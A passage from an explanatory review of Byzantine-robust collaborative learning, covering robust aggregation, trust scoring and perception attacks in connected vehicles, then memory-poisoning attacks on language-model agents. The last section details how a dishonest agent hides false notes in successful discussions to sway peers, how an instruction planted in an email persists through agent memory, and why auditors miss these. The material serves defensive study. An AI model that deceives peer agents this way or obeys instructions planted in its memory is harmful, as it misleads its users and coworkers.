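Robust rules alone are still not enough to protect the learner. Suppose each of the two honest cars finds its road dry or icy with equal probability each morning, independently of the other. The liar always sends what a car on a dry road would send. The median is then a dry reading whenever at least one honest car sends one, which happens on 75% of mornings. The prediction therefore averages 0.65 instead of the correct 0.50, and the expected regret is at least *σ*²*T*/8, or about 0.011 per round.

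*Momentum* removes most of this error. Each honest participant keeps a running average of its gradients and takes its step along that average:

- new average = *ν* × new gradient + (1 − *ν*) × old average

With *ν* = 0.01, momentum discounts old gradients like a forgetting factor of 0.99. A single morning's reading has a standard deviation of 0.30 around 0.50, but in the running average this falls to about 0.02. The two honest cars now send almost the same message, which makes *ζ* in the guarantee small, and a liar that copies the higher message shifts the prediction by only about 0.01.

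Dong and colleagues prove that if *ν* and the step size both shrink at a suitable rate, the regret is of order √*T*, or of order ln *T* with steps that shrink like 1/*t*. Both momentum and the assumption about the data are necessary. When one honest car is always on ice and the other always on dry asphalt, each car's running average settles on the value for its own road. The cars disagree as much as before, and the regret is again *σ*²*T*/2.

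Momentum also slows the response to change. With *ν* = 0.01, the first reading from a newly frozen bridge makes up only 1% of a car's running average. The theorem doesn't cover a freeze, because the distribution of the readings changes overnight.

Nor does the theorem show that cooperation is worthwhile when some peers lie. The noise term in its bound is proportional to

- (*σ*²/*h*)(1 + *h*²*C*²)

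where *h* is the number of honest participants. The paper points to the division by *h* as the benefit of collaboration. But unless *C* is tiny, the *h*² in the second factor outweighs it. With 25 honest participants, five liars and the trimmed mean, the full formula in the proof gives a noise term about 23 times as large as for one honest agent learning alone. The bound may be very loose, but a fleet can't rely on it as evidence that pooling pays.

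### The experiments

Dong and colleagues tested all eight rules with 30 participants, five of them Byzantine. In the three attacks they tested, the Byzantine participants reversed the sign of their true messages, sent large random numbers, or all sent copies of one honest participant's messages.

In the first experiment, the participants fitted a linear model with ten coefficients to artificial data. When they all drew from the same distribution, robust rules without momentum had linear regret. With shrinking steps, five of the seven rules kept regret sublinear when the liars sent random numbers or copied others, but not when they reversed their signs. With momentum, every robust rule had sublinear regret under every attack.

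The team then gave three groups of ten participants data from three different distributions. Regret grew linearly for every robust rule without momentum, even when nobody attacked. Adding momentum sometimes increased regret. This fits the friction example, in which a median ignores an honest minority whether or not there is a liar.

A second experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. When the images were spread at random among participants, the plain mean failed against reversed signs and random numbers, while the robust rules still classified digits well and improved further with momentum. When each participant had images of only one digit, none of the robust rules did well, with or without momentum. Only three of the 30 participants had images of any given digit, so a rule that favours the majority probably discarded much of what they had learned. The team ran the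 MNIST experiments only once because computing the regret took so long.

A third test trained a larger network to recognize objects in photographs, with five participants and one liar. In the version with differing data, each participant had pictures from four of the ten categories. Accuracy was lower than with evenly spread data, but the robust rules still gave some protection. Partly overlapping data may therefore be much less harmful than the extreme split in the MNIST test.

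More data doesn't seem to remove the harm that Byzantine agents cause. Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, studied how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. They found that the part of this gap caused by Byzantine agents depends on how much the honest agents' data differ and does not shrink as each agent collects more samples.

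### How many connections a serverless fleet needs

Agents that gossip without a server can trim extreme values themselves. In the usual method, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), each agent discards up to *F* of its neighbours' values that are above its own, starting with the highest, and up to *F* that are below, starting with the lowest. It then averages the rest with its own value. *F* is the largest number of liars the agent allows for among its neighbours. The agents don't need to know who the liars are or how the rest of the network is connected (*r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, 2017).

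*Resilient consensus* means that all honest agents end up with the same value, somewhere between their lowest and highest starting values, whatever the liars send. Whether W-MSR achieves this depends on the network's *r-robustness*. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) states the main theorem, which goes back to work by LeBlanc and colleagues in 2013. If no honest agent has more than *F* liars among its neighbours, a (2*F* + 1)-robust network is enough, but a 2*F*-robust network may not be.

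The robustness of a network of *n* agents is at most *n*/2, rounded up, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) notes that connecting every agent to every other achieves this. The theorem therefore applies only to fleets of at least 4*F* + 1 agents.

| Liars among an agent's neighbours | Neighbours each agent needs, at least | Agents in the fleet, at least |
|---|---|---|
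| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | 21 |

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains that having many neighbours is not enough. Suppose ten cars on an icy road all communicate with one another, and so do ten cars on a dry road. Each icy car is also linked to a different dry car, so every car has ten neighbours. With *F* = 1, each icy car receives nine values of 0.20 and one of 0.80, and discards the 0.80 as too high. Each dry car discards its single 0.20. The two groups never agree, even though no car is lying. Similarly, in the earlier line of three cars with *F* = 1, car B discards car A's evidence of ice, so none of it reaches car C.

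The requirement is weaker in some settings. If there are at most *F* liars in the whole network and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, a less demanding version of robustness is both necessary and sufficient. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, show that agents need fewer direct links if they relay one another's messages over several hops. Their analysis allows for the later arrival of values from distant agents.

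Even when consensus succeeds, the guarantee is modest. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) defines a safe result as any value between the honest robots' lowest and highest starting values. If one honest car has measured 0.20 on the bridge and the others still assume 0.80, a final value of 0.80 counts as safe.

### Results that report lower regret

Some papers report sublinear regret despite Byzantine peers. They measure something else or assume that honest agents face the same problem, so they don't contradict the linear result.

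*Distributed Online Optimization with Byzantine Adversarial Agents* (Sahoo, Gokhale and Kalaimani, 2021) combines gradient descent with trimming in a (2*F* + 1)-robust network and proves a regret of order (ln *T*)². It was already known that no algorithm can always find the minimum of the honest agents' plain average loss when adversarial agents take part, even if the losses never change, so the paper uses a weighted average instead.

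The trimming process determines the weights, so the lying agents' behaviour can affect them. At least *F* + 1 honest agents are guaranteed a minimum weight of *ξ*^*R*, where *R* is the number of honest agents and *ξ* is below 1. With *ξ* = 0.5 and 20 honest agents, this minimum is only about one in a million.

Changing the weights can make the friction example look harmless. If the dry car's loss were weighted 99% and the icy car's 1%, the best prediction would be 0.794. A learner stuck at 0.80 would then have almost no regret, although its prediction would be as wrong for the icy car as before.

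Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games*, change the measure in another way. Their agents belong to groups whose costs depend on one another's decisions, and they seek an equilibrium, a set of decisions that no group could improve on by changing only its own. To calculate regret, the researchers score each honest agent's decision as if every other agent, including the liars, had already chosen its equilibrium decision. This regret grows sublinearly under certain conditions, but it leaves out the costs that the liars' actual decisions impose on everyone else.

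The linear term tends to return when the plain goal is kept. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) study power stations that share out the demand for electricity without a central controller, in 288 five-minute steps a day. The stations exchange a number that works like a price, and each combines its neighbours' numbers by a robust rule. The team proves that the excess cost, compared with the best plan for each step, grows linearly, as does the bound on the accumulated mismatch between supply and demand. They call linear growth in both inevitable under Byzantine attacks, although a better rule slows it.

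Honest agents can achieve sublinear regret without changing the goal when they all learn about the same thing. One such problem is the *bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and observes only the reward of the one it chose, like a driver trying different routes to work. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) explains that a small amount of false data can cause linear regret in ordinary cooperative methods. Its method nearly preserves each agent's reduction in regret from cooperation, even with Byzantine agents.

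*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for agents that learn sequences of actions from rewards. If all honest agents explore copies of one environment and follow the same policy, the regret is close to the best possible even when slightly under a third of the agents report false data.

Their method for combining reports also deals with the false precision that did so much damage on the bridge. Suppose four honest cars have taken 80, 50, 40 and 30 readings there, and a liar claims a million readings averaging 0.80. With one liar in five, the server first reduces the two largest counts to the third largest, so the liar's million readings count as 50.

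The server then computes a range of plausible values for each car, which is narrower for cars with more readings. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.1, the range extends about 0.05 either side of the car's average for 50 readings and about 0.06 for 30. The server finds the largest set of cars whose ranges all share a value and averages only those cars' reports. The honest cars' ranges overlap near 0.20, while the liar's runs from about 0.75 to 0.85, so the server excludes the liar.

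A dishonest car could stay in the set by reporting an average about 0.09 too high. If every car had a hundred times as many readings, the ranges would be a tenth as wide, and the dishonest car could shift its average only a tenth as far. More data helps because every honest car is measuring the same friction. That is nearly true of cars that cross the same bridge within a few minutes, unless they share a sensor fault, but not of cars on different roads.

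## How can an agent decide which peers to trust?

Robust aggregation uses only the reported values, so it treats a car with a long record of accurate reports the same as one that appeared a minute ago. An agent can also verify the sender's identity, compare the report with its own sensor readings, and track how often the sender has been right. Each check stops some false reports, but a car with valid credentials and a good record can still send one about a place that no other agent can observe.

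### Signed messages and certificates

Connected cars sign their messages using a pair of linked numbers called keys. Each car keeps its private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the content of each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a report from the bridge gives 0.20 and somebody changes it to 0.80 on the way, the check fails.

The public key alone doesn't show that the sender is a real car. The car attaches a *certificate*, a statement that the key belongs to an authorized vehicle, signed by an authority that receivers already trust. A person at the roadside with a laptop and a radio has no certificate, so receivers ignore their messages.

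But a valid signature doesn't make a report true. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* that an owner might alter the data a car sends, or an attacker might break into a legitimate car.

A signature makes senders accountable because a receiver can keep the signed message as evidence. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2023, updated January 2026) specifies how trusted vehicles and roadside units report suspicious behaviour to a central Misbehaviour Authority. If such an authority concludes that a car is faulty or deliberately sending false information, the certificate system can revoke the car's credentials, either by sending receivers a list of certificates to reject or by refusing to issue new ones when the current ones expire.

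Revocation protects the fleet from later messages, but it comes too late for a car that is seconds from the bridge. If certificates last a week and the system only refuses renewals, receivers may keep accepting messages for up to seven days from a car known to be dishonest. The authority also has to judge accusations, since a dishonest car can accuse an honest one.

Privacy rules make it harder to keep records on peers. Cars switch between short-lived certificates so that strangers can't track them, but this also prevents a receiver from linking a car's reports today to its reports last week. If several of a car's certificates are valid at the same time, the car could pose as several cars.

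### Comparing reports with the car's own sensors

A car can test its peers by checking whether their data fit what it senses itself. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, turned this idea into a defence called ROBOSAC, which works in four steps:

1. The car detects objects using only its own sensors.
2. It picks a random group of peers and detects objects again with their data included.
3. It compares the two lists of objects. If they are similar enough, it uses the combined result.
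4. If they aren't, it picks another group. When it runs out of tries, it relies on its own sensors.

Testing groups can take fewer checks than testing every peer separately, but a larger group is more likely to contain a liar. If a fraction *α* of the peers are liars, the probability of finding at least one clean group of *s* peers in *N* tries is

- 1 − (1 − (1 − *α*)^*s*)^*N*

The table gives the number of tries needed for a 99% chance.

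| Fraction of liars | One peer | Group of two | Group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 40% | 6 | 11 | 57 |
| 60% | 10 | 27 | 448 |
| 80% | 21 | 113 | 14,389 |

When a car doesn't know the fraction of liars, ROBOSAC starts by trusting everyone and tries smaller groups after each failure.

The formula underestimates how many tries a small fleet needs because it treats each pick of a peer as independent. Suppose one of five peers is lying and the car needs a group of four honest ones. The formula gives nine tries for a 99% chance of finding such a group. But only one of the five possible groups excludes the lying peer, so nine random tries find it with a probability of 87%, and a 99% chance takes 21 tries.

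Measurements in *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fit this count. ROBOSAC always looked for the largest clean group, and it averaged 4.9, 10.4, 8.3 and 4.7 checks per frame as the fraction of liars rose from 20% to 80%. The corresponding numbers of possible groups are 5, 10, 10 and 5.

The same study measured how much ROBOSAC helps when two of five vehicles send disruptive data. The score is average precision out of 100 when the vehicles merge features with one common method.

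| Situation | Detection score |
|---|---|
| All vehicles cooperate, no attack | 80.7 |
| Attack, no defence | 10.7–17.0 |
| Attack, ROBOSAC | 64.1 |
| Own sensors only | 56.4 |

ROBOSAC prevented the collapse and kept about a third of the benefit of cooperation. Some of the loss was unavoidable because fewer honest vehicles remained to cooperate with.

### What the car cannot see

Those attacks disrupted the whole picture, which makes them easy to notice. In tests by Tao and colleagues, ROBOSAC stopped every crude attack, but only 12% to 15% of the precise attacks that faked or hid a single vehicle.

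This happens because ROBOSAC compares lists by their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of objects that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct objects across the two. Suppose a car detects 20 objects alone. If a liar adds one fake vehicle, the similarity is 20/21, or 0.95. If an honest peer adds ten real vehicles hidden behind a building, the similarity is 20/30, or 0.67. Any threshold strict enough to reject the liar would also reject the honest peer.

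Every check that relies on the car's own sensors has this problem. A report is most useful when it describes something the car can't see, but then the car has nothing to compare it with. On the dry approach to the bridge, the car has no reading from the ice, only its prior estimate of 0.80, which agrees with the liar's report.

CAD, the defence based on shared maps of free and occupied space, uses other peers to fill part of the gap. Tao and colleagues built an attack that learns from these maps which areas the honest cars cannot see. They tested it on 300 simulated scenes with invented vehicles and 300 with hidden ones, each with three to five cars. The table gives the share of attacks that CAD stopped.

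| Attack | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a vehicle, single frame | 83.5% | 32.0% |
| Inventing a vehicle, three-frame persistence | 100% | 63.2% |
| Hiding a vehicle, single frame | 90.1% | 78.2% |
| Hiding a vehicle, three-frame persistence | 98.0% | 84.2% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 62% in defence success is the relative fall from 83.5% to 32.0%. It applies only to vehicles invented in single frames, with CAD as the defence. Against ROBOSAC, the new method was slightly worse than the earlier one at inventing vehicles, though ROBOSAC stopped few attacks of either kind. An attacker has less choice when hiding a vehicle than when inventing one, because it cannot choose where the real vehicle is.

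CAD stopped 15.1% of the new method's fake vehicles with one honest car, 32.0% with two and 36.2% with three. The attack depended on accurate maps. When the researchers introduced errors into 30% of the attacker's map information, CAD stopped 52.1% of the fake vehicles. A fleet could therefore gain some protection by sharing less map information, but honest cars need the same maps to check one another.

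Roadside sensors can cover places that no car can observe. Zhang, Mao and Feng (2026), in *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks*, describe a system that predicts how each vehicle would normally move and flags those that move differently. They report high accuracy and few false alarms on real traffic data. The system detects an attack by its effect on a car's driving, so it may raise the alarm only after the car has accepted false information.

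### Scoring a peer's track record

When an agent can't check a report directly, it can consider how the sender's earlier reports turned out. A simple Bayesian trust score uses only the number of confirmed reports, *c*, and refuted reports, *r*:

- score = (*c* + 1)/(*c* + *r* + 2)

This score is the probability that the peer's next report is right, if every accuracy from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start. A peer with 20 confirmed reports and one refuted report scores 21/23, or about 0.91.

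| Confirmed | Refuted | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Suppose the bridge is either icy or dry, both are equally likely beforehand, and peers make mistakes independently. A score of 21/23 means the odds that a report is right are 21 to 2, or 10.5 to 1. If two peers with that score report ice, the odds of ice are 10.5 × 10.5, or about 110 to 1.

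Now a third peer, with 100 confirmed reports and none refuted, says the bridge is dry. Its odds of being right are 101 to 1, so the odds of ice fall to 110/101 and the probability of ice drops from 99% to 52%. But that peer may have earned its score by truthfully reporting dry roads all summer, without giving anything up, and then lied once in a report that mattered.

The score also reacts slowly afterwards. One refuted report lowers it from 0.99 to 0.98, and it falls below 0.50 only after 101 lies. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it falls below 0.50 after seven lies, but about 30 honest reports then bring it back to 0.90.

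Heavier penalties catch liars sooner but also lower the trust scores of honest peers with noisy sensors. If each refuted report counts as ten, the score of the peer with 20 confirmed reports and one refuted falls to 0.66. An honest peer that is wrong one time in 20 would stay near that score however long it took part.

Separate scores for different conditions work better in this example. A hundred confirmations from warm days would leave the third peer's score for freezing mornings at 0.50, and its report of a dry bridge would not change the odds. Limiting any one peer's influence, whatever its score, would also reduce what a liar gains by building up trust.

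Every such score depends on somebody deciding which reports were right. Suppose the peer with 20 confirmed reports and one refuted report correctly warns of ice on five mornings, but each time a lorry salts the bridge before the next car crosses. If the software counts all five warnings as refuted, the peer's score falls from 0.91 to 0.75, although the fleet needed those warnings.

### Getting an honest peer blamed

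An attacker can deliberately make a defence distrust an honest car, which Liu and colleagues call *trust poisoning*. In their TrustFlip attack, all the cars are honest and nobody tampers with a message. The attacker places a physical object on the road that most cars detect but one car, the victim, does not. The defence then treats the victim's honest data as suspicious.

MATE, one of the defences tested, keeps a Bayesian trust score over ten frames. A car gains trust when its tracked objects match the combined picture and loses trust when it fails to report an object it should be able to see. The table gives the strongest result on simulated data for each of three defences. The figures are shares of frames, except for MATE's, which are shares of ten-frame runs.

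| Defence | Victim penalized, no attack | With attack | With attack and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| LUCIA | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |

On real recordings, MATE penalized the designated honest car in 27.8% of runs without an attack and in 55.2% of runs under attack. Even the rate without an attack is concerning, because noisy detections were enough to make honest cars disagree.

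Losing the victim's data had a moderate effect on detection overall. In MATE's worst case, average precision fell by 4.2 points. The largest fall in the main tests, 6.0 points, occurred with LUCIA in a set-up where the attack hardly changed how often the victim was penalized, so most of that loss probably came from the object itself. Excluding the victim from every frame would lower average precision by 5 to 11 points. The danger is greater when the victim is the only car that can see a particular pedestrian.

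TrustFlip barely affected ROBOSAC because one object hardly changes a long list of objects, which is also why ROBOSAC misses a single fake vehicle. Liu and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, since a defence that reacts to small disagreements can detect subtle false reports, but an attacker can also use it against honest cars.

The proposed remedy is a self-check. Each car applies the defence to its own data and marks doubtful areas as uncertain, and the other cars leave those areas out of its trust score. A lying car can't use the mark to protect a fake vehicle, because receivers also ignore that car's data from the marked area. But the car could still mark an area to withhold what it sees there without losing trust.

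### When every vehicle may lie

Most of these defences assume that the receiving car's own data are sound. Yu and colleagues drop that assumption, because an attacker can interfere with a car's laser scanner from outside. Their defence, PRBI, compares each frame with the last one it accepted as reliable. The Jaccard similarity between the objects in successive frames was about 0.8 in normal driving, but rarely exceeded 0.3 under the attacks they tested.

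When the similarity falls below 0.35, PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups and tests each group's combined detections against the earlier frame. It records the group's pass or failure for every vehicle in that group, and these counts serve as each vehicle's track record.

PRBI also uses the counts to estimate the number of liars. In a random split, each liar has a one-in-two chance of falling outside a given group, so a group is free of *k* liars with probability about 1/2^*k*. If a quarter of all results are passes, the estimate is two liars. In the next split, PRBI puts that many of the most suspicious vehicles in one group and everyone else in the other, and it repeats this until the estimate settles.

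With five vehicles, up to four of them malicious, PRBI needed 2.5 checks per frame on average, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. It identified every malicious vehicle and wrongly accused honest ones only when two of the five were malicious, at a rate of 6% with the standard settings. In the test with two malicious vehicles where ROBOSAC scored 64.1, PRBI scored 69.9. It recovered 79.4% to 86.9% of the precision lost to the attacks. (The paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of the original precision, which is a different quantity.)

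The estimate takes much longer to settle in larger fleets. It settled within about four frames for five vehicles, but took about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20, which is 50 seconds at ten frames a second.

The 2026 papers make very different assumptions about honesty:

| Study | Dishonest vehicles | What the defence relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Trust poisoning (Liu and colleagues) | None | Agreement between cars |
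| Attack on unseen areas (Tao and colleagues) | One, among three to five cars | The honest cars' combined view |
| PRBI (Yu and colleagues) | Up to four of five, possibly including the receiver | A correct first frame and at least one honest vehicle |

An honest majority is therefore not enough to make a fleet safe. Its members can't expose a fake vehicle in a place none of them can see, and they may wrongly outvote an honest car that has a different view.

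PRBI tolerates the most lying peers, but only against attacks that disrupt the detected objects as a whole. One fake or missing vehicle among 20 would leave the similarity near its normal level, far above 0.35. Yu and colleagues argue that an attack that leaves the similarity high has not seriously affected perception. This is reasonable for the detected objects as a whole, but missing a pedestrian in front of the car would be serious even if the similarity stayed high.

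PRBI also handles changing behaviour only in part. It still identified all the malicious vehicles when they attacked only every third or fifth frame. A vehicle can't build up trust by behaving honestly before an attack, because PRBI starts counting when a frame looks wrong. But the method assumes that the set of malicious vehicles is fixed and that they all attack in the same frames. Once its estimate has settled, the published algorithm excludes the vehicles it has identified and stops testing the rest, so it would not check a vehicle that started lying later.

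## What happens when language-model agents learn from one another?

The dishonest peers in earlier sections mostly sent numbers or sensor data. Agents built on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, mostly exchange text, and they can learn from it without changing the model's parameters. The software saves a written record of each finished task. When a similar task comes up, it copies the most relevant records into the *context*, the text the model reads before it answers. In experiments, a false claim in such a record usually misled agents far more often than the same claim from a peer in conversation.

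### Learning by looking up old records

Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested a simple memory of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. A team of agents finishes a task. If the answer is correct, the software stores the whole discussion.
2. When a new task arrives, a separate neural network turns its text into a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists.
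3. The software finds the three stored records whose lists are closest to the new one.
4. Every agent on the team receives those records, labelled as successful past experience, together with the task.

Other designs store something shorter. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that keep written feedback on their own attempts and agents that condense many memories into general lessons.

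Suppose a language-model agent plans routes for a delivery fleet, and its memory holds two records from mornings at −2 °C, one of a van that had good grip on the bridge and one of a van that slid. A Kalman filter would combine the two reports, weighting each by its precision. The language-model agent instead reads both records and writes an answer, with no formula that fixes how much each one counts.

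A written record has no stated variance, and an agent can make a tentative claim sound more certain when writing it down. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents' notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

Agents can't take the average or median of a set of records either. They can still vote on final answers, but agents that have read the same records tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes aren't independent.

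A model may also read a record as an instruction, which can't happen when the record is only a number, such as 0.80. Lin and colleagues cite work in which a sufficiently prominent record overrode the user's explicit request and determined which tools the agent used.

False text also spreads differently from a false number. Gossip dilutes a number, so each car in the earlier line of three ended up with only a third of the change that one reading had caused. Text, however, can pass from agent to agent without weakening. The same survey describes a simulation of up to a million agents chatting in random pairs, in which an input that made models ignore their safety rules spread from one agent to the next. If every affected agent passes on such an input in every round, the number of affected agents can double each time, so the input could spread from one agent to a million in as few as 20 rounds.

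### A false note in a correct answer

In Ahn and Chang's experiment, one agent in a team of three is dishonest. This agent can't edit the memory and can influence it only through what it says in the discussion. It knows in advance one later question, the *target*, and the wrong answer it wants the team to give.

The team works through ten other tasks before each target task. In up to three of these, the dishonest agent solves the task correctly but adds a note that presents a false claim as a correction for cases like the target only. The note doesn't apply to the current task, so the team still answers correctly, and the software stores the discussion, including the note, as a success. If the memory returns that record during the target task, the dishonest agent urges its peers to apply the note.

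All three agents ran on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. They debated each question in two rounds. In the first, they answered independently, and in the second, they read each other's answers and revised their own. A majority vote decided the team's answer, so the dishonest agent had to persuade at least one of its two honest peers.

The researchers used 100 target questions from each of three multiple-choice sets. MMLU-Pro contains reasoning problems, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams. They also repeated the experiment with G-Memory, a structured memory that extracts general insights from past tasks. It gives the team one past discussion and three insights instead of three full discussions.

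With the simple memory, the attack reduced the number of correct answers from 83 to 52 on MMLU-Pro, from 83 to 16 on TruthfulQA and from 67 to 12 on MedMCQA. The table covers only the questions that the team answered correctly without an attack, and shows how many of those answers changed to the attacker's chosen wrong answer. It also separates the effect of the stored record from the effect of the dishonest agent's arguments.

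| Memory and questions | Claim made directly, no record | Record alone, dishonest agent absent | Record and dishonest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| Simple, TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Simple, MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| Structured, MMLU-Pro | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| Structured, TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% |
| Structured, MedMCQA | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% |

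With the simple memory, the record alone did several times as much damage as the direct claim, even though all three agents answering the target were honest in that case. Ahn and Chang conclude that the claim is more credible because it appears in the record of a past success.

They also measured the honest agents' confidence, using a second model, Gemma4-31B, whose answer probabilities they could read. With the false record in context, honest agents gave the attacker's answer an average probability of 0.61 in the first round, before seeing any peer's answer. When the dishonest agent instead made the claim directly, the probability in the second round was 0.03.

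This fits the credibility explanation, but the record had other advantages. It was in the context from the start, while the direct claim arrived only after the honest agents had first answered. The memory could also return up to three discussions that each contained the note. To separate these effects, researchers could show agents the same claim in the first round without describing it as past experience.

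The evidence is weakest for the structured memory on TruthfulQA. The full attack changed 27 of 79 answers there and the direct claim changed 20, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions had only two options, so every new mistake counted as a success for the attacker, and the team ran each condition only once.

### Questions that agents can work out again

The false note almost always entered the memory, because it rarely stopped the team from solving the earlier task. A trust score based on correct answers would therefore have rated the dishonest agent highly. The simple memory then returned at least one false record for 87% of the MMLU-Pro targets and for nearly all targets outside MMLU-Pro.

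Once the memory had returned a false record, the team gave the attacker's answer in 38% of cases on MMLU-Pro, compared with over 80% on the other two question sets. Ahn and Chang suggest that agents resist false records better when they can redo the reasoning and see that the record contradicts it.

Agents can't derive a medical fact in this way, and an agent that knows the fact may still follow false guidance. One question was about giving drugs that make the womb contract to a patient with heart disease. When the dishonest agent made its claim directly, an honest agent named the drug such a patient should avoid and rejected the claim. When the false record was in its context instead, an honest agent acknowledged the same problem but followed the record's guidance.

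For a fleet, a report about the road is closer to the medical question. An agent can calculate a stopping distance from a friction coefficient and spot an error in another agent's calculation, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether the bridge is icy this morning.

The structured memory helped mainly because it returned false records less often, in 51% to 58% of cases. Part of the reason may be that it returned one discussion instead of three. If three of ten stored records are false, three records chosen at random include at least one false record 71% of the time, while a single record chosen at random is false 30% of the time. A memory with thousands of records would make the attack harder, although an attacker can pick earlier tasks that resemble the target.

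The researchers also tested an auditing agent, which reviewed the discussions and flagged suspicious behaviour. They counted an attack as stopped if the auditor flagged the target discussion or any of the three discussions chosen for the notes.

| Questions | Simple memory, before and after auditing | Structured memory, before and after auditing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 32.5% → 15.7% | 22.2% → 7.4% |
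| TruthfulQA | 79.5% → 45.8% | 34.2% → 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 79.1% → 67.2% | 39.5% → 27.6% |

The auditor did worst on the medical questions, probably because it could check those claims no better than the agents could. It also ran after the fact and removed nothing from the memory, so the figures hold only if somebody acts on every flag in time. That is impossible when the only flag is on the target discussion itself.

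The attacker in this study knew the order of the tasks and the exact question to come. This assumption is strong for an office assistant but weaker for a fleet, because anyone can predict that vans will cross a particular bridge on the next freezing morning.

### How long a false record lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single false instruction through sequences of up to 60 tasks. Their benchmark has 155 such sequences, covering office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and supports five memory systems. One agent works through each sequence, so the benchmark tests what an agent learns from its own past rather than from peers.

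The researchers insert the instruction once, into something the agent reads during a task. An email might claim that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. The email is gone when the next task begins, so the instruction can influence later tasks only through the agent's memory.

The table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work, and the agent uses GPT-5.6-Luna. For the last column, another model first improved the instruction's wording over several rounds of trial runs.

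| Memory system | What it stores | Later tasks for which it returned the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Obeyed, improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | Layers of memory | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 33% | 8% | 9% |

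Graphiti nearly always stored the instruction but returned it least often. In one run the researchers inspected, it had saved the full text, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, which left out the instruction. Better wording hardly changed how often Letta returned the instruction, but the agent obeyed in 64% of the tasks where it received the instruction, up from 24%.

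The instruction also multiplied, because an agent that obeyed it could store an account of what it did, which put the instruction into memory a second time. With the improved wording, A-MEM returned at least one of these later copies in 63% of the tasks for which it returned the instruction. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies can make an instruction look like established practice. This is similar to what happened when the two robots kept exchanging estimates and became overconfident, but a text memory has no variance that engineers could monitor for warning signs.

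A fuller memory weakened the effect. When the researchers first loaded each memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation and then ran mixed sequences of tasks, the agent obeyed in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. The success rates in Ahn and Chang's study, where the memory held at most ten earlier tasks, may therefore be too high for a fleet with a long history. But low rates still add up over many tasks. With Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, the agent obeyed at least once in 45% of the sequences.

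### Summaries that pass the filter

Many agents store summaries instead of full discussions, and a message can still influence them through a summary that no longer contains its wording. Wang and colleagues simulated 200 pairs of online discussions that differed only in the first agent to reply, which was hostile in one version and constructive in the other. Later agents read a running summary and the message they were answering.

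The researchers scored all the text with a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and treated anything below 0.5 as clean. Every summary was clean, and those in the hostile discussions averaged 0.085. Yet the replies that followed them averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive discussions. Some of that 0.140 gap came from the message each agent was answering, since the gap was only 0.097 when agents read just the summary.

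Rewriting toxic summaries after they were finished helped little, leaving a gap of 0.086. Keeping toxic messages out of the summary update left a gap of 0.103. The gap fell below 0.001 when the software removed or rewrote hostile messages before they entered either the transcript or the summary.

The study measured tone, not false facts, and its main experiments used gpt-4o-mini, a model from 2024. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap without any protection was only 0.015, less than two standard errors from zero. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the model or details of the set-up.

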